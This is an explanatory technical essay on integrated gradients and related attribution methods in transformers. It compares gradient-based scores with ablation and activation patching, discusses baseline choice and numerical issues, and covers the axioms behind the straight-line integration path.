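# Integrated gradients, path importance in transformers, and how both compare with causal interventions

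## Components, gradients and interventions in a transformer

Integrated gradients (IG) divides a neural network's output among the parts of its input, such as the pixels of an image or the words of a sentence. It scores each part by adding up gradients along a straight line from a neutral reference input, the baseline, to the actual input. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a model's behaviour by its internal computations, now use the same sum to score attention heads, neurons and the connections between them in transformers, the networks behind today's language models.

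Researchers usually check such a score against an intervention. They switch a component off, or overwrite it with its value from another run, and measure how the output changes. Interventions are slower than gradients on a large model, so it matters a lot how closely the gradient score tracks the measured change.

### The transformer as a graph

A transformer language model takes a text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a score for every token that might come next. At each token position it holds a vector, a list of some hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vector starts out as the token's embedding, its entry in a learned table, and every layer then adds something to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. At any depth,

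residual stream = embedding + the outputs of all earlier layers.

Attention blocks and MLP blocks alternate, each adding to the residual stream. An attention block consists of several parallel heads, each of which moves information from one token position to another. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) block is a small network of neurons that handles every position separately. Both kinds of block read from the stream through one linear map and add their result back through another. After the last layer, a final linear map called the unembedding turns the vector into one number, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A higher logit means that the token is more likely to come next. Most transformers also rescale the stream before each block reads it. This rescaling is not linear, which is one reason simple arithmetic on components gives wrong results.

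Much of the experimental work uses GPT-2 small, an old model with 12 layers. Each layer has 12 attention heads and one MLP block, for a total of 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks.

Because the stream is a sum, a block in layer 9 reads the output of layer 2 directly, without layers 3 to 8 having to pass it on. This makes the transformer a dense graph. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, use a definition in which the nodes are the model's components, and an edge runs from one node to another wherever the output of the first is a direct input to the second. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, count about 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small, treating a head's query, key and value inputs as separate. Queries and keys determine which positions the head attends to, and values determine what it copies from them.

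The researcher chooses how fine-grained the graph is. A node can be a whole layer, a head, a single neuron, or a neuron at one token position. "Component" here means any part of the network, including a connection, that a researcher can score or switch off. A circuit is a small subgraph that researchers propose as responsible for a behaviour.

### A number for the behaviour, and two runs to compare

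Whether a component matters depends on what it is supposed to matter for, and the experiment needs that as a single number. The standard test case comes from Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". The metric is the logit difference:

logit("Mary") − logit("John").

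If the two logits are 15 and 12, the difference is 3, and the model gives "Mary" about 20 times the probability of "John" (e³ ≈ 20). Over 100,000 sentences of this kind, GPT-2 small had an average logit difference of 3.56 and gave the correct name the higher logit 99.3% of the time. The average probability of the correct name was only 49%, because many words besides the two names can follow "to".

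That gap is one reason to prefer the logit difference. A component that merely favours names over other words raises both logits, so its effect cancels out. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives another reason, which is that components add to logits. A contribution of 2 logits is therefore the same size whatever the other components do, while its effect on a probability can be 1 percentage point or 40. But the logit difference also rises when the wrong answer becomes less likely, so an intervention that only damages the model can look like an improvement.

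Most experiments then compare a clean run, which uses the original prompt, with a corrupted run, which uses a contrasting prompt that has a different answer and ideally differs in only one respect. In the John and Mary sentence, making Mary the giver is enough to change the answer to "John", and the metric should turn negative. Both prompts still have a shop, two names and the same grammar, so comparing them picks out the parts of the model that track who is giving to whom, but not the parts that recognise names in general.

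The choice of contrasting prompt determines what activation patching locates. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, comparing "The Colosseum is in" with "The Louvre is in" locates where the model processes the landmark, while comparing it with an Italian version of the same sentence locates where the model processes the language.

### Switching a component off

Ablation replaces a component's output with an uninformative value, such as zero or its mean over a dataset. The choice of value can change the result a great deal. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) zeroed the heads of a translation model one at a time. Only 8 of the 96 self-attention heads in its encoder made a statistically significant difference to translation quality, and in 4 of those cases zeroing the head improved the translations.

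Activation patching is more targeted. It overwrites a component's activation, the value it computes on a given input, with its value from another run. *PatchLens* (2026), a paper on explaining such techniques to non-experts, sets out the procedure as three forward passes, a forward pass being one ordinary run of the model from input to output:

1. Run "The Eiffel Tower is in" and save the activations.
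2. Run "The Colosseum is in" and note the output.
3. Run the Colosseum prompt again, but overwrite one activation with the saved one.

If the third output shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris", that activation carried information that tells the two landmarks apart.

In both techniques, the model recomputes everything after the change. If the change is in layer 4, a head in layer 10 receives an altered residual stream, so its output changes too. The measured difference includes all these downstream effects, which is why researchers treat it as causal evidence about the model. We call this difference the leave-one-out effect, meaning the change in the metric when one component alone is set to a different value and the later layers respond.

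Patching can go in either direction. Putting a clean activation into the corrupted run tests whether that activation is enough to restore the right answer, while putting a corrupted activation into the clean run tests whether the right answer depends on the activation it replaces. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the two tests are not symmetric. If the right answer needs both components A and B, restoring A in the corrupted run doesn't recover it, because B is still corrupted, but corrupting A alone in the clean run makes the answer wrong.

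It helps to write all this with gates. A gate is a number *g* from 0 to 1 that slides a component from its baseline value *b* (zero, a mean, or the value from the corrupted run) to its actual value *a*:

component's output = *b* + *g*(*a* − *b*).

Michel and colleagues put such a variable on every attention head, with only the values 0 and 1 allowed. Later work lets it vary continuously: in Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, it sits on edges, with 0 for full ablation, 1 for full retention and mixtures in between. Write *F* for the metric as a function of all the gates. Then

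leave-one-out effect of component *i* = *F*(gate *i* at 0, all others at 1) − *F*(all gates at 1).

A negative value means that the component was helping.

Some papers reverse the gate scale. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026), 0 is the clean run and 1 is the full patch. The formula is also ambiguous when several gates change at once, because closing an early gate changes what a later component computes. Michel and colleagues multiply the later head's new output by its gate, while Zhang and colleagues add a fixed multiple of the difference between the two original runs. The two methods agree for a single gate if they use the same baseline value, but they may differ when several gates change.

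### The gradient as a cheap guess

A gradient is a local rate of change. It gives the amount by which the metric would rise per unit of change in an activation, for a very small change, with the model's weights held fixed. If the metric rises by 0.5 per unit at the current activation, and the intervention would lower the activation by 3 units, the obvious guess is that the metric will fall by 1.5. For an activation with many entries, one multiplies entry by entry and adds up the products:

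estimated effect = gradient · (new activation − old activation).

The estimate is exact if the metric is a linear function of the activation. Otherwise it can be wrong, because it assumes that the slope at one point holds over the whole distance between the actual value and the baseline. For example, if the metric is *a*², the actual value is *a* = 3 and the baseline is 0, ablation changes the metric from 9 to 0, an effect of −9. The slope at 3 is 6, so the estimate is 6 × (−3) = −18, twice the true effect. The slope at 0 is 0, so an estimate using the slope at the baseline would be 0, and the component would appear to have no effect.

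Differentiating with respect to a component's gate gives the same number, because by the chain rule the derivative of *F* with respect to the gate is (*a* − *b*) times the gradient with respect to the component's activation. With a baseline of zero, this is activation times gradient. Michel and colleagues averaged its absolute value over data to decide which heads to prune. Nanda applied the estimate to pairs of clean and corrupted prompts in *Attribution Patching*, which is also the name of the method.

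People accept the error because the gradient method takes less computation. An intervention needs a forward pass for each component and each prompt, whereas one backward pass computes the gradient of the metric with respect to every activation in the model. Kramár and colleagues estimate the effects of all components for a pair of prompts with two forward passes and one backward pass.

| | Interventions | Gradient estimates |
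|---|---|---|
| Work per prompt pair | One forward pass per component, plus the original runs | Two forward passes and one backward pass for all components |
| Result | Measured effect, later layers recomputed | Guess from the slope at one point |

Nanda calculates that patching each head separately at each position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 forward passes in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers of 25 heads. The gradient version takes about as much compute as four forward passes, a 30,000-fold difference, since a backward pass takes roughly twice the work of a forward one. Nanda concedes that the comparison is a little unfair, because a researcher could first patch each head at all positions together, then test separate positions only for the heads that matter. For single neurons, though, exhaustive patching would probably remain impractical even with this kind of shortcut. Kramár and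 colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron nodes in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. They rank components by the gradient estimate and then run real interventions in that order, starting with the highest-ranked.

### Two meanings of "path"

In the toy metric, we can correct the guess by averaging the slope as *a* moves from 0 to 3, instead of using the slope at one end. The slope rises steadily from 0 to 6, so its average is 3. Multiplying that by the change in *a*, also 3, gives 9, which is exactly what the component adds to the metric. IG makes the same correction by averaging the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the actual value.

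That line is a path in the mathematical sense, a continuous curve through the space of possible values. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) uses the word this way for the segment from an activation *a* to its patched value *a* + δ, which consists of the points *a* + *t*δ with *t* between 0 and 1. This kind of path is not a connection between components. The model may never produce the intermediate values on any real text.

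The other meaning concerns the wiring. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, take a network with two blocks, *f*₀ and *f*₁, each adding its output to the stream:

output = *x* + *f*₀(*x*) + *f*₁(*x* + *f*₀(*x*)).

The input *x* appears four times, once for each way through the network:

- straight to the output
- through *f*₀ only
- through *f*₁ only
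- through *f*₀ and then *f*₁

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, likewise write of multi-step paths when one internal feature influences another by way of a third.

From here on, "integration path" means a curve from baseline to actual value, and "route" means a chain of components from input to output. Paper titles and method names that contain "path" stay unchanged, as in path patching (an intervention on chosen routes).

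Each further block doubles the number of routes, since a route can go through the block or skip it. The 24 blocks of GPT-2 small give almost 17 million routes, even without splitting attention into heads or tracking token positions. The output also does not automatically divide among the routes. In the formula above, *f*₁ receives the sum of *x* and *f*₀(*x*), and unless *f*₁ is linear, there is no single correct way to divide its output between them. Elhage and colleagues could write the logits of small attention-only models as a sum with one term per route, because such a model is linear once the attention patterns are frozen. Ameisen and colleagues also freeze the attention patterns, along with the scaling factors in the normalization steps, and replace the MLP blocks with a more tractable substitute. Their graphs therefore leave out how components influence where the model attends.

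An integration path and a route through the network can both appear in one calculation. When a gate on one of the route's edges is raised from 0 to 1, the edge's value traces an integration path while the route stays the same.

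## Integrated gradients: definition, calculation and baseline

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced IG to explain single predictions. In one application they scored the words of questions given to a network that predicts what type of answer each question needs. The phrase "how many" pushed the network towards a number, as one would hope, but the name "charles" pushed it towards yes or no. The method needs only the trained network and its gradients. The score of feature *i* is

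IGᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂*F*/∂*x*ᵢ at the point *x*′ + *α*(*x* − *x*′)] d*α*

where

- *F* is the network's output as a single number, such as the score of one class or a logit difference, here as a function of the input
- *x* is the actual input, and *x*ᵢ is one feature of it: a pixel value, or one entry of one token's embedding
- *x*′ is the baseline, an input of the same shape that stands for absence
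- *α* gives the position on the integration path, from the baseline at 0 to the actual input at 1
- ∂*F*/∂*x*ᵢ is the gradient with respect to feature *i*.

The integral is the average slope for feature *i* along the line, and the factor in front is the difference between the feature's input and baseline values. All features share *α* as a single gate, so they move from their baseline values to their input values in step. For text, a token's score is the sum of the scores of all the entries in its embedding.

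### Why the scores add up

The scores of all features sum to the model's output at the input minus its output at the baseline. This property is called completeness, and its proof has three steps.

1. Treat the output along the line as a function of *α* alone: *g*(*α*) = *F*(*x*′ + *α*(*x* − *x*′)).
2. By the chain rule, its slope *g*′(*α*) is the sum over all features of (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × ∂*F*/∂*x*ᵢ.
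3. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, integrating *g*′ from 0 to 1 gives *g*(1) − *g*(0), which is *F*(*x*) − *F*(*x*′).

Integrating the sum in step 2 term by term gives the IG scores, so

IG₁ + IG₂ + … + IGₙ = *F*(*x*) − *F*(*x*′).

The proof needs *F* to be continuous and to have a gradient almost everywhere, which holds for the usual building blocks of neural networks.

Completeness lets people read the scores as shares of a total. In a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a target such as a protein, Sundararajan and colleagues found that pairs of bonded atoms accounted for 46% of one molecule's score and all other pairs for −3%. But completeness fixes only the total, so other ways of dividing it also satisfy completeness. One is to give the entire total to the first feature. Another is to integrate along a curve instead of a straight line, which generally produces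 different scores.

### Saturation

The standard example has one feature and one ReLU, a function that returns its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise:

*f*(*x*) = 1 − ReLU(1 − *x*).

A function of one feature can equal *x* up to *x* = 1 and stay at 1 after that. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, its output rises from 0 to 1, and the only feature must be responsible. A gradient estimate multiplies the slope at one point by the distance from the baseline to the input, so it gives the feature a score of 0 if it uses the slope at the input, which is 0, and a score of 2 if it uses the slope at the baseline, which is 1. Integrated gradients (IG) averages the slope along the line from the baseline to the input. The slope is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so the average is 0.5, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives 1, the correct change.

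A function saturates where its output stops changing with its input. Saturation is common in networks that produce probabilities. Once a word has pushed a probability close to 1, weakening the word slightly barely changes the probability, so the gradient is close to zero. The word then looks unimportant even though it raised the probability. IG also includes the gradients at weaker versions of the word, before the function saturates.

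If the gradient is zero along the whole line from the baseline to the input, IG also gives zero. This is the right answer for that baseline, because the output is the same at both ends and there is no difference to divide among the features. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) presents such a case as a failure, using a ReLU that stays off all the way from a baseline of (−1, −1) to the input. A baseline whose line to the input crossed the point where the ReLU switches on would give nonzero scores, so the example shows the effect of the choice of baseline.

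### Calculating the integral

For a real network nobody can solve the integral by hand, so software replaces it with a Riemann sum:

1. Choose a number of steps *m*.
2. For each *k* from 1 to *m*, form the point *x*′ + (*k*/*m*)(*x* − *x*′) and compute the gradient of *F* there.
3. Average the *m* gradients.
4. Multiply each feature's average by *x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ.

With *m* = 1, the only point is the input itself, and the result is the ordinary gradient estimate. Each additional step requires another forward and backward pass, although many steps can run in one batch.

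In the ReLU example, the true value is 1, and the estimate is 0.8 with 5 steps, 0.9 with 20 and 0.98 with 100. These figures take the slope at the kink to be 0, as most software does. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually came within 5% of the integral. For a highly nonlinear translation network, they used 100 to 1,000 steps.

By completeness, the computed scores should add up to the difference between the network's output on the input and its output on the baseline, which gives a way to check the calculation. If they don't, "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" recommends using more steps. The check can miss errors, because a score that is too high for one feature can cancel one that is too low for another.

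A baseline of zero makes the numerical problem harder in a transformer because of LayerNorm, a common form of the rescaling that a transformer applies before each block. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation, with a tiny constant added to the variance to avoid dividing by zero. Halving the vector also halves the standard deviation, so the result hardly changes. On a line that starts from the zero vector, almost all the change in the result therefore happens right next to the baseline. *LibraGrad* (Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar, 2024) proves that IG scores through LayerNorm tend to zero as the constant shrinks, if the number of steps is fixed.

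The error can be calculated for a single LayerNorm whose input entries have a standard deviation of 1 and whose constant is 0.00001, a common setting. At *α* = 0.05, the first of 20 sample points, the output has reached 99.8% of its final value. The 20-step sum recovers only about 0.5% of the change, and even 300 steps recover only about half. Where a model adds position embeddings to the stream, the vector doesn't shrink to zero, so the problem is milder.

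Mehri and colleagues found no benefit from integrating gradients in an image transformer. They deleted the highest-scoring parts of images first and measured how much the predictions worsened, with higher numbers indicating a better attribution method. Averaged over four datasets, IG with 50 steps scored 36.6, the input times its gradient scored 37.0, and random attributions scored 26.9.

Reducing the completeness gap doesn't necessarily make the scores more useful. In *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, Enguehard (2023) computed IG for BERT, an older language model, classifying film reviews as positive or negative. Going from 50 to 250 steps reduced the gap from 0.304 to 0.055. But hiding the top-scoring 20% of words lowered the model's confidence by almost the same amount, 0.345 with 50 steps and 0.352 with 250.

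### Choosing a baseline

An IG score measures an input feature's contribution to the difference between the model's output at the input and its output at the baseline *x*′, so the score depends on the choice of baseline. Bau Lab's *Week 7* course notes on attribution list several options for language models, including zero, padding, mask and average embeddings, and advise students always to justify their choice.

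| Baseline | The scores explain the difference from | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Black image | An image with nothing in it | Black pixels always score 0 |
| Zero embedding | A text of all-zero vectors | Not a text the model could receive |
| Padding embedding | A text of filler tokens | May lie close to some real words |
| Mask embedding | A text with its words hidden | Many language models have no mask token |
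| Dataset mean | An average input | The average of many words is not a word |
| Contrasting prompt | One particular other text | Tokens shared by both texts score 0 |

The zeros in the table come from the factor *x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ, which is zero when a feature has the same value in the input and the baseline. The feature's attribution is then zero, however much the network relies on it.

The scores can change with the baseline. For example, let *F* = *x*₁ × *x*₂, with the input (2, 3), so the output is 6. From the baseline (0, 0), the slope for *x*₁ is the current value of *x*₂, which rises from 0 to 3 and averages 1.5. Multiplying this average by the distance of 2 gives *x*₁ a score of 3. The slope for *x*₂ averages 1 over a distance of 3, so *x*₂ also scores 3. From the baseline (1, 0), the slope for *x*₁ still averages 1.5, but the distance is only 1, so *x*₁ scores 1.5. The slope for *x*₂ now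 averages 1.5 over a distance of 3, so *x*₂ scores 4.5.

| Baseline | Score of *x*₁ | Score of *x*₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| (1, 0) | 1.5 | 4.5 | 6 |
| (2, 0) | 0 | 6 | 6 |

The output is 0 at all three baselines, so the attributions sum to the same total for each, and completeness can't be used to choose between them.

Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline where the network's output is near zero. They add that the baseline should carry no signal of its own. For example, someone could slightly alter a photograph of a microscope so that the network's score for "elephant" is zero. The altered photograph would meet the first condition, but if it were used as the baseline, the attributions for an elephant picture would partly reflect the microscope. A black image and an image of random noise both meet the second condition, and Sundararajan and colleagues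 prefer black because it may show edges more cleanly.

For text they recommend the zero embedding, though they concede that it isn't a valid input, because training tends to give unimportant words short embedding vectors, and a vector of length zero is the limit of that trend. Enguehard objects that the padding embedding, which can also be zero, is untrained and could happen to lie near a meaningful word. The mask embedding is trained, since models like BERT learn to fill in masked words. In Enguehard's tests with DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, hiding the top 20% of words by IG score lowered the model's confidence by 0.251 with the padding baseline and by 0.445 with the mask baseline.

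Most current language models are trained to predict the next token, without masks. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) avoid the problem in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* by building Steerling-8B, a diffusion language model. It is trained to restore masked tokens, so its mask embedding is a trained representation of "no information at this position". They argue that the whole integration path therefore consists of states that occur in training. That seems too strong, because training includes masked tokens and real ones but not, for example, a vector 40% of the way between them.

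Using a contrasting prompt as the baseline at least makes both ends of the path real text. For example, the baseline for the previous section's sentence about Mary and John could be a prompt in which Mary is the giver. The two prompts differ at one token, so IG on the input embeddings assigns that token the whole difference in output. Swapping the token and rerunning the model would give the same number with less computation. Contrasting prompts are more useful for scoring hidden activations, which can differ in many places even if the prompts differ at only one token.

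### Points between words

A language model's vocabulary is a finite set of points in the embedding space, and the integration path runs through the gaps between them. For example, no word lies 40% of the way from padding to "friendship". Images don't have this problem to the same degree, because a slightly darker photograph is still a photograph. For text, IG adds up gradients at points where the model was never trained to produce sensible outputs.

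IG also moves all the words at once, so at the midpoint of the path every word is halfway between its baseline and its original value. Enguehard argues that this mixture may mean nothing, or something quite different from the original sentence. Sequential Integrated Gradients instead moves one word at a time. Its baseline for word *i* is the original sentence with only that word masked, and it runs the ordinary IG calculation from that baseline once for each word.

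Completeness now holds separately for each word. The scores for the entries of word *i* add up to

*F*(sentence) − *F*(sentence with word *i* masked),

which is the leave-one-out effect of masking the word, with the sign reversed. Enguehard then divides all the scores in a sentence by the same number, which doesn't affect their order. So apart from numerical error, the method ranks words exactly as one would by masking each in turn and running the model again, with no gradients at all. The gradients only add detail about the individual entries of the embedding. The word scores no longer sum to the effect of masking the whole sentence.

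Enguehard compared the methods on BERT and two related models, DistilBERT and RoBERTa, using three datasets of English film reviews. In seven of the nine combinations of model and dataset, hiding the top 20% of words lowered confidence more when the words were ranked by the sequential scores than when they were ranked by IG. For BERT on the first dataset, confidence fell by 0.392 with the sequential scores and by 0.345 with IG. Because the test hides words, a method equivalent to hiding them one by one has an advantage.

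Computation time increases with the length of the text. On sentences of about 25 words, the sequential method with 10 steps takes about as long as IG with 250 and did slightly better (0.373 against 0.352). But scoring 2,000 longer reviews on one graphics card took around five days for BERT and another five for RoBERTa.

### Tests on newer language models

In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) concluded that integration made attributions worse in the language-model settings they explored. They tested six open models with 1 to 4 billion parameters on predicting the last word of a story passage and the last word of a German-to-English translation, using 1,000 texts for each task. They computed IG in 20 steps from a baseline of all-zero embeddings. The main comparison was with input × gradient, which is the same calculation with one step, so it isolates the effect of the other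 19 steps.

The test replaced each method's highest-scoring 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens with zero vectors and measured the drop in the log-probability of the correct word. The table gives the combined size of the drop, where larger is better. Random choices of tokens scored between 0.18 and 0.42.

| Model | Story: IG | Story: input × gradient | Translation: IG | Translation: input × gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
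| LLaMA-3.2 1B | 1.19 | 1.28 | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| LLaMA-3.2 3B | 0.69 | 1.12 | 0.61 | 0.77 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.71 | 1.72 | 1.36 | 1.35 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Gemma-3 1B | 0.69 | 1.56 | 0.87 | 1.36 |
| Gemma-3 4B | 1.50 | 1.70 | 1.34 | 1.17 |

IG was clearly worse in six of the twelve comparisons, about equal in five and better in one. These results are more mixed than the paper's conclusion suggests, and they depend heavily on the model family. On Qwen, integration made no difference, but IG still needed about 20 times the computation.

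Liu and colleagues traced the problem to the start of the integration path. In one example, the plain gradient linked the model's prediction of "liberal" to the word "Columbia", while IG attributed it mostly to the first few tokens. When they plotted the gradients along the path, those near the zero baseline were concentrated on the earliest positions and were large enough to dominate the average. They attribute this pattern to attention sinks, the tendency of attention heads to direct much of their attention to the first tokens regardless of what those tokens are. Further along the path, function words such as "and" often had the largest gradients.

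The explanation is plausible, but several design choices limit how far the benchmark's results apply to IG in general. It used 20 steps, the bottom of the range that Sundararajan and colleagues suggested, and a zero baseline, where LayerNorm makes coarse sums least reliable. Liu and colleagues also scored each token by the length of its vector of IG scores rather than the usual sum of the entries. This gives up completeness and discards the signs, so a token that counts against the correct word can rank as high as one that supports it.

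The results also depend on how tokens are removed. When the test replaced tokens with padding embeddings instead of zeros, IG still did worse than input × gradient in all four LLaMA comparisons, but matched it in the other eight. On Gemma, all the gradient methods scored nearly the same in this version of the test.

Another comparison from the same year came out the other way. Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a larger model from the LLaMA family. They zeroed the top-scoring tokens in one run and all the other tokens in another, and combined the two results into one score. IG beat input × gradient on all three datasets:

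| Dataset | IG | Input × gradient | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual sentences | 14.57 | 8.69 | 8.56 |
| Reading comprehension | 61.61 | 29.15 | 1.75 |
| Film reviews | 11.12 | 1.69 | 1.49 |

On two of the three, input × gradient did barely better than chance. The two studies differ in model size, tasks and scoring, so it isn't clear which difference reversed the result. Liu and colleagues' finding is therefore best read as a warning about zero baselines on input embeddings in some small models. It doesn't settle whether integration helps when both ends of the path are activations from real runs.

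## What the axioms settle about the choice of integration path

Completeness holds along any reasonable curve from the baseline to the input, so it gives no reason to prefer the straight line that IG uses. Sundararajan and colleagues defended the line with a list of axioms, which are properties that a good attribution method should have. They claimed that IG is the only method of its kind that satisfies all of them. This claim is false as stated. Later theorems single out the straight line, but only by adding more axioms.

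### Path methods

Let *γ*(*t*) be a curve that starts at the baseline *x*′ when *t* = 0 and reaches the input *x* when *t* = 1. It gives feature *i* the score

*A*ᵢ = ∫₀¹ [∂*F*/∂*x*ᵢ at the point *γ*(*t*)] × *γ*ᵢ′(*t*) d*t*

where *γ*ᵢ′(*t*) is the speed at which feature *i* moves. On the straight line this speed is always *x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ, and the formula becomes IG. A path method fixes one curve for each pair of baseline and input, without regard to *F*.

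*Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* (Lerma and Lucas, 2021) illustrates how the path affects the scores, using *F* = *x*₁ × *x*₂ and paths from (0, 0) to (1, 1). With *x*₁ on the horizontal axis, the score of *x*₁ is the area under the path, and the score of *x*₂ is the area above it within the unit square. The straight line gives ½ to each. The curve *x*₂ = *x*₁² gives ⅓ to *x*₁ and ⅔ to *x*₂, and moving *x*₁ from 0 to 1 before changing *x*₂ gives 0 and 1.

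Most of the theory assumes a monotone curve, on which no feature reverses direction. To see why, suppose *F* = *x*₁ + *x*₁*x*₂, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 0). Only *x*₁ differs between them, so a monotone curve keeps *x*₂ at 0 and gives *x*₁ the whole change of 1. A non-monotone curve could lower *x*₂ to −1, raise *x*₁ to 1, and then return *x*₂ to 0. On this curve *x*₁ scores 0 and *x*₂ scores 1. If *x*₂ goes to 1 instead of −1, the scores are 2 and −1.

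### The axioms

| Axiom | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | If input and baseline differ in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature's score is not zero | 1 − ReLU(1 − *x*), going from 0 to 2, must give *x* a nonzero score |
| Dummy | A feature that *F* does not depend on scores 0 | *x*₂ scores 0 in *F* = *x*₁² |
| Linearity | The scores for *aF* + *bG* are *a* times the scores for *F* plus *b* times those for *G* | Scores for a logit difference are the scores for one logit minus those for the other |
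| Implementation invariance | Networks with equal outputs on all inputs get equal scores | 2*x* and *x* + *x* give *x* the same score |
| Completeness | The scores sum to *F*(*x*) − *F*(*x*′) | *x*₁ × *x*₂, going from (0, 0) to (2, 3), has scores that sum to 6 |
| Symmetry preservation | If swapping two features never changes *F*, and they have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, they score the same | *x*₁ × *x*₂, going from (0, 0) to (1, 1), gives ½ to each |

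Sundararajan and colleagues showed that implementation invariance rules out DeepLift and layer-wise relevance propagation, two methods that pass the output back through the network by special rules. They built two small networks that compute the same function, and each method gave the two networks different attributions. For components inside a transformer, the axiom applies to the function from component values to the output. This function can differ between two models with identical outputs, because their heads can be completely different.

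Every path method satisfies dummy, linearity, implementation invariance and completeness. Those with monotone paths also satisfy sensitivity, which the detour through *x*₂ = −1 violated. IG satisfies all six axioms.

Completeness needs a stronger condition than the one the previous section took from the 2017 paper, which was a continuous *F* with a gradient almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas give Cantor's staircase as a counterexample. It is continuous and climbs from 0 to 1, but its slope is zero almost everywhere, so integrating the slope gives 0 instead of 1. They require instead that *F* has limited steepness (Lipschitz continuity) and that the gradient exists at almost every point of the integration path. Networks can break the second requirement. For example, the function max(*x*₁, *x*₂) has a crease along *x*₁ = *x*₂, and the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) runs along it, so IG is undefined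 for that path.

### The 2017 uniqueness argument

The argument that IG is unique goes as follows:

1. Friedman proved in 2004, for problems of sharing a cost, that only averages of monotone path methods satisfy completeness, linearity and dummy.
2. Attribution has the same mathematical form as cost sharing, so the theorem carries over to neural networks.
3. Among path methods, only the straight line preserves symmetry.

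Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledged that averages over many integration paths, such as Shapley values, can also satisfy every axiom. They set these averages aside largely because they require too much computation.

Friedman's result does not transfer to neural networks. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) re-examined its assumptions in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*. In cost sharing, each feature is one participant's demand and *F* is the total cost. Higher demand never lowers the cost, the baseline is zero, and nobody pays a negative share. A network's output can fall as a feature rises, so its scores must be allowed to be negative, which makes non-monotone curves admissible. Scores from these curves also satisfy completeness, linearity and dummy, but they are not averages of scores from monotone curves. For example, the function *x*₁ + *x*₁*x*₂ never falls as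 either feature rises from 0, so every monotone curve gives both features scores of at least 0, but the detour through *x*₂ = 1 gave a score of −1.

Lundstrom and colleagues fix this step by adding another axiom, non-decreasing positivity, which requires that no score be negative if *F* never decreases along any monotone path from baseline to input. A smooth function has bounded slopes on a bounded region, so adding a steep enough linear function makes the sum non-decreasing. Friedman's theorem then applies to the sum, and linearity lets the scores of the added function be subtracted. The result extends to ReLU networks if almost all the curves avoid running along creases.

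The symmetry step fails more simply, because the axiom applies only to features that have the same value as each other in the baseline and in the input. The 2017 proof uses a baseline of all zeros and an input of all ones, so the axiom covers every pair of features. If one feature gets ahead of another along the path, one can build a symmetric function that changes only during that stretch, and the two features get unequal scores. All features must therefore move in step in this case. For an input of (2, 1) and a baseline of (0, 0), the axiom requires nothing, and the path can bend.

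Lerma and Lucas give a formula for such a curve, which becomes straight whenever the two features have equal values at both ends. For the input (2, 1) it yields *x*₁ = *t*² + *t* and *x*₂ = *t*². With *F* = *x*₁ × *x*₂, the scores are 0.83 and 1.17, whereas IG gives 1 and 1. They say that their curves are always monotone, but for the input (3, 1), *x*₂ decreases at first. The uniqueness claim still fails, because Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, give a counterexample that is always monotone. They also tried a stronger symmetry axiom, under which swapping the values of two interchangeable features swaps their scores, but bent curves satisfy that as well.

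### What does single out the straight line

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove four replacement theorems. In each, IG is the only method that satisfies the listed axioms.

| Axioms | Methods considered | Functions |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetry preservation, affine scale invariance | Methods that use one monotone curve | Smooth functions and ReLU networks |
| Linearity, completeness, non-decreasing positivity, affine scale invariance, proportionality | All methods with a baseline | Smooth functions and ReLU networks |
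| Linearity, completeness, dummy, symmetric monotonicity | All methods with a baseline | Smooth functions; ReLU networks if non-decreasing positivity is added |
| A fixed rule for products of powers, continuity | All methods with a baseline | Smooth functions |

"Smooth" here means analytic (equal to a power series near every point), and the ReLU results hold wherever IG itself exists.

Under affine scale invariance, changing a feature's units, for example from Fahrenheit to Celsius, must not change the scores if the model is adjusted to match. This closes the gap in the symmetry argument because every feature that changes can be rescaled to go from 0 to 1. Symmetry then requires the rescaled features to stay equal along the path, and undoing the rescaling gives the straight line. The axiom is also reasonable inside a network, since doubling a neuron's output and halving the weights applied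 to it leaves the computation unchanged. But the theorem covers only methods that use a single path, and Shapley values also satisfy both of its axioms.

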